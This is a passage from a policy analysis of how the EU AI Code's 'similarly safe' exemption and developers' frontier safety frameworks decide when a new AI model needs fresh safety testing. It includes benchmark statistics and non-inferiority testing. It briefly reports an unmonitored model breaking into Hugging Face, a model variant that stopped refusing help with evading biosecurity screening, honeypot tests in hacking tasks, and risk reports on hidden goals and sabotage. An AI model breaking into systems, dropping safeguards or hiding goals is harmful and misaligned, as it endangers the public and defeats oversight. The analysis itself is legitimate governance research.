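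Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

### What makes another model similarly safe

The new model also has to meet three conditions. First, after going through the Code's process for identifying risks, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. A model that gains a web browser, like the March release in the first section, might fail this condition for cyberattacks.

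Second, the new model must not outscore the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark by more than "a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer must run them to the Code's normal standard for evaluations, which includes serious attempts to draw out what the model can do.

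Third, there must be no known difference between the models that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. This condition covers many differences that benchmarks miss. According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an independent evaluator of AI models, the developer of Claude Opus 4 judged that the model might have reached a threshold for biological risk and added safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was on the market before the Code, so it could serve as a reference model. But a new model with the same biology scores and weaker safeguards would not be similarly safe, because the safeguards are part of the reason for accepting the original's risk.

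The third condition's weakness is that it covers only known differences. A developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found the rest. The developer's own evaluations must still include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which reduces this problem, but the developer benefits if that testing finds no differences.

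Gemini 3.6 Flash shows how strict the second condition could be. METR lists MLE-Bench, the test of machine learning engineering, as one that developers might use for loss of control. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher on it than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to call a minor gain. If MLE-Bench counted as a relevant light-weight benchmark, 3.6 Flash could hardly qualify for that risk with 3.1 Pro as its reference. It might still qualify for other risks.

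### What a developer can skip

| Duty | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Not required for the risk in question |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | Not required for the risk in question |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the model's report | Not required |
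| Published summary of the developer's framework | Not required if all the developer's models qualify |

Skipping external evaluation saves the most, mainly because of the time it takes. The Code suggests that a public call for evaluators might stay open for 20 business days, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Done one after the other, the two steps would take about eight weeks, roughly twice the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

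The other reductions in developers' work are smaller. A model that scores no higher than an earlier one often won't be among the developer's most capable, so it may not need updates every six months anyway. Developers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Most of the Code still applies. The developer must complete the four steps of the full assessment, including its own evaluations. After release, it must monitor the model, report serious incidents and update its report after material changes. It must also keep the weights secure, unless a separate exemption applies because the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Its report to the AI Office must explain how both the new model and the reference model meet their conditions.

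METR's template is more permissive, allowing developers to simplify their reporting and run lighter evaluations that only confirm that the model is within established bounds. Appendix 2 offers some support for this, since it mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. However, external evaluation is part of that assessment, so the phrase may refer only to external evaluation. The narrower reading seems better, because the Code grants specific relief in four places and the measure on the developer's own evaluations isn't one of them. METR also warns that its template may not fully comply with the Code.

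Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a developer has used the exemption. The developer justifies its use in a report to the AI Office, and the exemption removes the duty to publish a summary of that report. Unless developers volunteer the information, only the AI Office can count how often they rely on the exemption and check whether those models later caused problems.

### From descent to similarity

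An earlier version of the exemption depended on ancestry. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March of that year, developers promised to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, summarises the conditions for a "safely derived model":

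- **A safe original.** The original model had been through the Code's risk process, was on the market and had no unresolved safety or security flaws.
- **Direct descent.** The developer made the new model from the original by distillation, quantisation, fine-tuning, other post-training, or better safety measures.
- **Equal or lower risk.** The new model scored no higher on benchmarks of general ability, the developer foresaw no new risk scenarios, and nobody could reasonably expect the change to increase general abilities or weaken safeguards.

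The final Code no longer requires a model to be descended from the one it is compared with. A developer can now use the exemption for a small model trained from scratch, which the draft did not allow even if the model was weaker than an existing one in every respect. The same goes for a model made by repeating a pre-training run with different random starting weights. Quantised copies could qualify under either version.

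The benchmarks also changed, from tests of general ability to "relevant" ones. These are better for judging a particular risk, because general scores may not reflect a gain in one dangerous field.

The final Code doesn't explain why the drafters replaced descent with similarity, but the principles stated in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggest one reason. The drafters wanted to keep duties proportionate to risk and avoid unnecessary proxies, and descent is a poor proxy for similar risk when a developer has trained the new model to do more.

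The number of models may also have mattered. In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited an estimate by Epoch AI that the rules on systemic risk would cover only about 25 models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. An exemption for any model behind the frontier, whatever its ancestry, would spare providers some of the work for many of these models.

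The draft required both descent and equal scores, and descent gave some independent reason to expect the two models to match in ways that nobody had tested. The final Code drops the descent requirement, so two models can have equal scores and nothing else in common. The inference that they are similarly safe then depends entirely on the benchmarks and the developer's knowledge of both models. Similarity is also harder for an official to check than descent.

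Some in industry wanted a much broader exemption from external evaluation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned submission in the same register, proposed making it optional. The Code would have encouraged external evaluation only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked in-house expertise and qualified assessors were available. The submission argued mainly that the Act allows internal testing, that the science of evaluation is young and that there are few expert assessors. The final Code requires external evaluation by default, so a developer must show that a model adds no material risk before skipping it. A developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may also proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

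### Why equal models often fail

Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, which makes "no higher" a difficult condition to apply. Suppose two equally capable models each have a 50% chance of answering any question on a 200-question benchmark correctly. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A gap of 5 points in either direction would be unremarkable.

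This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. But both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the standard error is smaller. If the models are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, it is about 3.2 points.

Now suppose the developer runs ten independent benchmarks and allows no margin at all. Ignoring ties, an equally capable model has an even chance of scoring no higher on each, so its chance of passing all ten is

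(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024,

or about one in a thousand. To have a 90% chance of passing, the new model would need to be about 11.5 points worse than the reference on every benchmark. Taken literally, the condition would exclude nearly all similar models and admit only much weaker ones.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposed relaxing the draft's version of this condition so that the new model would only have to score no higher in a majority of relevant categories, such as scientific reasoning, long documents, software engineering, and planning and tool use. With six categories, an equally capable model would pass about a third of the time. But a model could also pass if it were slightly worse in four categories and far better in the other two. If those two were software engineering and planning, it might be much better at carrying out cyberattacks. The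 final Code kept the requirement that all scores be no higher.

It added the allowance for minor gains instead, but gives no number for this or for the "negligible" margin of error. If a developer allowed each score to be up to 10 points higher (two standard errors), an equally capable model would pass all ten benchmarks 79% of the time. But a model that was truly 10 points better on one benchmark, and equal on the rest, would pass 41% of the time. A generous allowance for noise therefore also lets real improvements through, and a developer can justify a larger allowance by using fewer questions, which makes the scores noisier.

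### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is an acceptable substitute for an established one. Their standard method is a *non-inferiority test*. They choose the largest loss of effectiveness that would be tolerable and then test whether the data rule out a larger one, without trying to prove that the two drugs are identical.

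For AI models the direction is reversed, because the concern is that the new model is too capable. The steps are:

1. Before testing, choose a limit δ, the largest true gain that would not materially increase the risk.
2. Run both models on the same questions in the same set-up, and calculate the difference d (the new model's score minus the reference model's) and its standard error SE.
3. Accept the new model only if d + 1.645 × SE < δ.

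The number 1.645 gives a one-sided confidence level of 95%. A model whose true gain is exactly δ will pass only about 5% of the time, and one with a larger gain will pass less often. Noise now counts against the developer, who can reduce it by using more questions.

If the limit is 5 points and the benchmark has 200 questions, the standard error (SE) is 5 points, so the new model would have to score at least 3.2 points *below* the reference. With 2,000 questions, the SE falls to about 1.6 points, and the new model may score up to 2.4 points above the reference. The table shows the chance of passing all ten benchmarks under several rules, again assuming that the models' answers are independent.

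| Rule for each benchmark | Questions in each | Equal model passes | Model 10 points better on one benchmark passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score no higher | 200 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| Score at most 10 points higher | 200 | 79% | 41% |
| Non-inferiority, 5-point limit | 200 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Non-inferiority, 5-point limit | 3,100 | 90% | Below 0.01% |

Only the last rule distinguishes well between the two models, and it needs about 3,100 questions per benchmark. If the models are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, about 1,250 are enough. Using this many questions is feasible for multiple-choice tests, which a computer can mark, but much harder for long tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, where a benchmark may have only a few dozen problems. A developer could run each problem many times, but this shows only how the model does on those problems.

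The Code doesn't mention non-inferiority testing, but the method fits its wording. The allowance for minor gains that don't materially increase the risk corresponds to δ. The Code also requires developers to account for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which the 1.645 × SE term provides. This reading resolves an apparent conflict in Appendix 2, where one margin seems to help the developer and the other seems to hurt it.

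Statistics can't determine δ, though, because the right limit depends on how well benchmark scores predict dangerous behaviour. A 5-point gain on a biology quiz might make no practical difference, or it might reflect the one missing skill that an attacker needs. If both models score 99%, they may appear equal only because the questions are too easy to separate them. The lobby submission that proposed the majority rule also described many benchmarks as saturated in this way.

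### Choosing the reference model

A developer with several eligible models can choose which one to use as the reference, and nothing in Appendix 2 requires it to choose before seeing the new model's scores. This is another way for chance to affect the comparison. Suppose five earlier models are equally capable and each has a recorded score on a 200-question benchmark. The highest of the five scores will, on average, be about 4 points above the true value. A developer that picks that model and reuses its old score therefore gains about 4 points of slack on average, even though the model is no more capable than the other four.

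Retesting the chosen reference model on the same day and with the same tools as the new one removes this advantage. It also removes a bias in the other direction. Testers get better at drawing out what models can do, so a new model might beat an old recorded score only because the testers have improved.

The Code treats each risk separately, so a developer can apparently use one reference model for biological risk and another for loss of control. The new model might then combine two abilities that neither reference model had together, as with the merged model discussed earlier. Benchmark scores alone would not reveal this, but a careful developer should notice it under the third condition, because the combination is a known difference from both reference models.

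### Chains of comparison

Suppose model A scores 20 on a test of a dangerous ability, the alarm threshold is 30, and a gain of 2 points counts as minor. Model B scores 22 and qualifies for the exemption by comparison with A. If B can then serve as the reference for C, C for D and so on, the fifth model after A can reach the threshold even though every comparison was acceptable. If every model had to be compared with A, C would not qualify, because its score of 24 is 4 points above A's.

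The Code allows such a chain only if B can become a safe reference model. Because B came out after the Code, it qualifies only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Arguably it has, because the full process is a defined four-step procedure, and B's developer had to go through every step before release. The rule on external evaluation contains its own exception for similarly safe models, so a developer that used the exception still followed the procedure.

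The argument against B being a reference model is based on the end of Appendix 2. If A loses its status as a reference model and the developer can't find another, the developer must complete the parts of the "full" process that it had skipped or reduced for B. This implies that B had not completed the full process. On this reading, B can't be a reference model for the same risk until its developer completes the missing parts, for example by bringing in external evaluators.

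The second reading is better. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of small permitted gains would defeat that purpose. But the text doesn't expressly forbid chains, and a developer could adopt the first reading in good faith.

Even if the Code allows chains, the developer would still have to evaluate each later model itself and find the risk acceptable, so it should see the score approaching 30. But the last external evaluation could be five models old, and any mistake in the developer's method would have affected every model since.

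The AI Office could close this gap by stating in guidance that a reference model must have had an external evaluation for the relevant risk. Developers would then measure every later model against A until they paid for a new evaluation. If applied strictly, this rule would also disqualify many models on the market before the Code, so the AI Office would have to decide whether to keep the exception for them now that newer, fully assessed models can take their place.

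## Developers' frontier safety frameworks: how large a gain in capability calls for new tests

The Code's exemption compares two models' scores on a particular risk. Developers' own frontier safety frameworks usually begin with a broader comparison of a new model's capability with that of a model the developer has already tested. The developer runs a new assessment if the gain is large and otherwise relies on the earlier results.

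METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force, although the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it.

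### Effective compute and the first triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with numerical thresholds for new tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and at least every three months. That December, OpenAI (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

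Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

An efficiency of 2.5 means the older methods would have needed 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same performance. Suppose a developer trained its last model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and trains the next with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using new algorithms that are 2.5 times as efficient. The older methods would have needed 4 × 10^25 × 2.5 = 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so effective compute has grown fivefold.

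OpenAI's and Anthropic's early rules would both have required new tests for this model. Google DeepMind's would have required them only if three months of fine-tuning progress had also accumulated. Each company put a tested model in the same reference class as models whose capability gain over it was below a set limit, but the highest limit was three times the lowest.

How soon a ratio calls for new tests depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Progress at double that rate would fit two years' growth into one, which makes 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor r is

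months = 12 × ln r / ln g.

| Early trigger | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Unlike a fixed interval, a ratio makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. But training compute doesn't reflect some improvements, such as better fine-tuning and tools, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits to cover them. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

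The ratio also depends on an estimate of how efficient the developer's algorithms are. A developer knows how much computation it used, but to estimate efficiency it has to train smaller models with the old and new methods and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same score. The result varies with the skill tested. If a new method makes learning to program three times as efficient but hardly helps with chemistry, an average will understate the gain that matters for cyberattacks. Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this, since developers rarely publish even their raw training compute.

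### Why Anthropic gave up its numbers

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold ratio but extended the time limit from three months to six, because it had found that the three-month cycle led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that some had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

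A hurried test that understates what a new model can do may be worse evidence than a careful test of its predecessor, at least when the two models differ little. This is a reasonable argument for testing less often, but it is weaker when progress is fast, because the new model then differs more from its predecessor.

Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer. Under the first policy, a passing result was supposed to show that a model would stay below the dangerous level with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic was due to test again once effective compute had grown fourfold, which left a margin of 6 / 4 = 1.5 while the testing took place. But it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and it couldn't predict with confidence what a model would do at six times the scale, so it relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities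 improved fairly smoothly with scale, and accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

The fourfold rule became weaker without the buffer, which had tied the ratio to a model's distance from danger. A ratio alone allows every model the same proportional increase before new tests, even though a model far below a threshold has room to gain much more than one just under it. In place of the buffer, Anthropic required an argument that each model was sufficiently far from the threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling would add.

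Anthropic relied on the revised rule when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. According to the model's addendum, Opus 4.1 met neither the fourfold nor the six-month criterion, so the policy didn't require a full assessment, though Anthropic ran some of the tests anyway. The criteria were definite enough for the claim that Opus 4.1 didn't meet them to be right or wrong, although a critic could dispute Anthropic's estimate of effective compute.

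Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite that dropped the fourfold rule. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The changelog doesn't single out the ratio, but the policy itself suggests a reason for dropping it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which would leave little use for a fixed schedule of tests.

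The consequences of a bad result have changed too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now says it can't commit to its most ambitious safety standards unless other developers follow them, although it may still choose to pause. Reassessing a model therefore leads mainly to a published analysis.

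### The rules now in force

**Anthropic** publishes a risk report every three to six months on every model it has released to the public. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. If a model it uses only internally poses risks that significantly exceed those it has analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

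Under Anthropic's policy, the reference class is the set of models that are not significantly more capable than the strongest one the company has analysed. The policy gives no figure for "significantly". An analysis in a new model's system card counts, so that model can become the standard of comparison for the next one, and in a series of modest gains, no single gain might count as significant. The regular report limits this problem to about six months.

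The policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Anthropic therefore has to justify its choice of reference class, but the policy doesn't specify what a good justification would contain.

**Google** carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. Google treats later versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run", much as the Commission does. It still screens them, usually after each round of post-training, and assesses a version in full again if two conditions hold:

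- the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and
- Google believes that this gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

The screening takes account of a version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it can handle and its scores on general benchmarks. Google can also choose to run short versions of its dangerous capability tests. It may screen models behind the frontier the same way.

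Google compares each version with the last one it assessed in full, which prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. But the framework sets no expiry date for old assessments, so Google relies heavily on screening to detect when a new one is needed. If a version improved only in virology, its general scores might barely change, and Google would notice the improvement only if it had chosen to run the short biology test.

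Google has also kept a buffer similar to Anthropic's. It sets its alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to allow for progress before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress makes that margin too small.

**OpenAI** no longer uses a doubling of effective compute as a trigger for new tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant new features if they mean that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly.

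This rule comes closest to making new tests depend on whether the old evidence still holds, which is what matters for inheritance. It would probably cover the March release in the first section, which gained new tools. But it exempts models with no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and OpenAI can't exempt a model without first judging how dangerous it is. OpenAI can base that judgment on general benchmarks or automated tests, so the rule isn't strictly circular. It still needs some such evidence for every update, because it would otherwise miss unexpected gains.

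OpenAI deals with its legal duties in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does use the compute thresholds in the relevant laws.

Applying the three rules to some invented releases shows where they differ:

| Release | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model, weaker than the flagship at everything | Covered in the next regular report | Optional screening | Exempt |
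| Existing model with a new browser and code tools | Separate analysis if this makes it significantly more capable | Full assessment if the new abilities undermine the case for accepting the risk | Covered if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
| New version with equal abilities that refuses fewer harmful requests | Covered in the next regular report | No full assessment, since capability hasn't increased | Arguably covered, if the safeguards report relied on those refusals |

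The last row shows a weakness of using capability as the trigger for new tests. Post-training can change how a model behaves without making it more capable, so a developer needs another trigger for retesting behaviour.

### GPT-4.1 and the argument from the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports its safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded that system cards were the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing.

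Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, defended the decision the following month. He said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence. This is the ceiling argument from the first section. It is a fair reason to expect that GPT-4.1 could give no more information about making weapons than o3 could, but it has little bearing on whether GPT-4.1 refused harmful requests as reliably as o3.

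OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before it published the system card for o3 on 16 April, so at first nobody outside the company could check the o3 results that were supposed to provide an upper bound for GPT-4.1. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 in May. It could have avoided much of the criticism by explaining on the day of release, in a page or so, which earlier results it was relying on and why.

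### Gemini 3.6 Flash and a lowered threshold

Google gave such an explanation for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. As the first section described, it cited February's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran new tests only for cyberattacks. It was hard to deny that the first of the framework's two conditions was met, since 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro on a test of machine learning engineering. The case for skipping the other tests therefore depended on the second condition, which concerns what Google believes.

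The February results were also limited because Google had tested 3.1 Pro before it introduced *tracked capability levels* in April. These are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe, and one of them concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If 3.6 Flash was no stronger than 3.1 Pro, it was probably below the critical level, but Google could not show that it was also below the new, lower threshold without comparing 3.1 Pro's results with that threshold.

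The same thing can happen to any inherited result. A model passes relative to a particular threshold, and if the developer later lowers that threshold, the old pass may no longer count even though neither model has changed. The raw scores are still useful, which is a good reason to carry them forward instead of pass/fail results.

### Four changes to GPT-6

OpenAI documented four changes to its GPT-6 models between late September and mid-November 2026, and treated them quite differently.

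| Change | Where OpenAI documented it | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| "Dots", always-on agents (29 September) | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card | That dots use existing capabilities |
| Updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna (7 October) | Separate update | New tests of refusals, resistance to manipulation, health answers, false statements and alignment, among others |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card | Similar tests, plus harmful tasks for agents |
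| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | New system card | Dangerous capability assessments in all three areas that OpenAI tracks |

Dots are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) describes them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities", in effect arguing that Astra's safety evaluations still apply. That seems right for what the model knows, because the weights are the same, but it is less clear for risks that grow with time and independence, such as a long cyberattack. An agent that never stops has more chances to make a rare mistake than a model in a short test. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one hour out of 10,000, a 100-hour evaluation would miss it 99% of the time, but 1,000 agents running all day would do it more than twice a day.

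The new tests that OpenAI lists for Sol, Luna and Terra largely measure behaviour, such as whether users can persuade the models to drop their safeguards and whether the models obey warnings. In one test of Terra, OpenAI planted a temptation, known as a honeypot, in difficult hacking problems to see whether the model would leave it alone. Post-training can change all of these behaviours, so it makes sense to test them again after an update.

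OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 Preview System Card* covers the whole of the earlier GPT-5.6 family, in which Terra was the cheaper alternative to the flagship. If GPT-6.1 Terra is likewise weaker than GPT-6 Astra, the ceiling argument applies to its dangerous abilities, and the new tests cover the behaviour that the argument doesn't address.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes new assessments of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, although the model's name suggests a small update and it came out within three months of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both were "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. A reference class of just these two models would therefore be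 uniform in two of OpenAI's ratings but not in self-improvement, which supports the decision to test them separately.

### An outside retest of GPT-6.2

OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capabilities compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. A developer that had reused the predecessor's biology results would have had a roughly accurate estimate of the new model's capabilities in that area.

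SecureBio tested a variant of GPT-6 Astra without the separate filters that normally check for dangerous biology, to see whether the model itself would refuse to help people evade biosecurity screening. Earlier versions had refused such requests in this set-up, but the new variant rarely did, which meant that one of the two layers of protection had largely stopped working. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The fault would probably not have affected ordinary users, because the versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

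None of the capability triggers would have detected this, because the model had not become more capable in the relevant way. The retest was also fairly quick, so inheriting the old result would have saved less than three weeks. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported the problem four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November.

### Anthropic's reports on sabotage and misalignment

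Anthropic has sometimes avoided having to decide whether a new model has crossed a threshold by making an easier comparison with an earlier model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. By early 2026, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 that February, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

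This trigger is easier to apply than one based on whether a model could automate research, because it requires judging only whether one model clearly exceeds another. The comparison is always with the same model, so the standard can't shift over time. A false alarm leads at worst to an unnecessary report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses earlier models as evidence in another way. It claims that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere. The first of its four arguments is that Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes such goals unlikely. The others concern deliberately adversarial training experiments, the particular way Anthropic trained these models, and direct assessments of their alignment.

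The first argument uses all of Anthropic's earlier models as its reference class, which is small. Even if 20 earlier models had all been free of harmful goals, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also can't be certain that the earlier models were free of them, because the goals in question are ones that testers have failed to find. Long public use reduces this uncertainty, because a model with harmful goals would have had many chances to reveal them, but it doesn't help if the model was waiting for a rare opportunity.

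Anthropic doesn't rely on this argument alone. It lists as one limitation of its analysis that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide. The fresh alignment assessment matters most in that case.

The report concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2, and its chapter on misalignment covers all the others in about a page. One would expect this from a policy of analysing similar models together, and it is reasonable if the others are weaker and Anthropic trained them in much the same way. It is less reasonable for a model that Anthropic trained differently, even a weaker one, because hidden goals would come from the training rather than the level of capability.

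### Who decides that a gain is significant

In each framework, the developer judges what counts as "significantly", "materially" or "plausible". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security in Google's latest version but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. This reliance matters because, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may respond by moving the threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That may be sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but Google makes the decision itself, after the model has reached the threshold.

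*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, considers the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. This affects inheritance directly, because an existing safeguards report can exempt a later model, and a weak report wouldn't justify the exemption.

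Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Anthropic's experience supports this. It tried numerical rules for over a year and found that they led to rushed tests and called for predictions nobody could make with confidence. Anthropic has also added some outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must also get a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and omits information a safety researcher would need. In other cases, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of all or part of a report.

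Other numerical thresholds might still work even though one set failed. A developer could keep its experts' judgement as the main trigger for new tests and add a fixed limit, such as a full assessment after six months or after a stated rise in scores on tests for each risk. The experts could then order tests earlier but not put them off indefinitely. Anthropic's regular risk reports already work roughly like this, and Google's framework would benefit from a similar limit.

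Such judgements can go badly wrong. In summer 2026, a model that OpenAI was not monitoring broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model was unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both developments as signs of growing risk. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

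OpenAI's immediate response was a simpler rule that requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring takes roughly 20% more computation. The rule also groups models by capability, but it needs only a rough comparison with one named model, so OpenAI doesn't have to predict what each new model can do before deciding whether to monitor it. If OpenAI overestimates a model, it wastes some computing power.

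## How well ancestry, compute and benchmark scores predict a new model's behaviour

Grouping models by capability, shared pre-training or size of change justifies reusing a test result only if the models in a group are similar in the property the test measured. The most direct check would be to run the same dangerous capability tests on many frontier models and their successors and measure how much the results differ. Developers could do this from their own records, but most published experiments use small or older models and measure similarity less directly.

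The answer also depends on whether the test measured capabilities, propensities or safeguards. Safeguards here include refusals learned in training and any separate filters.

### Shared errors

If two models know the same things, they should also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

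Related models agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, whoever built them. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 5 points more agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points more on the Stanford leaderboard, where a shared company adds only 2.2 points.

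Outsiders often can't see a model's lineage, and its company and architecture are rough stand-ins for it. On the Stanford leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Models from different developers also make similar mistakes outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

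An equally accurate model from another developer may therefore predict a new model's knowledge nearly as well as a model from the same family. This gives some support to the Code's decision to drop descent as a criterion in its exemption for similarly safe models, at least for tests that resemble exam questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

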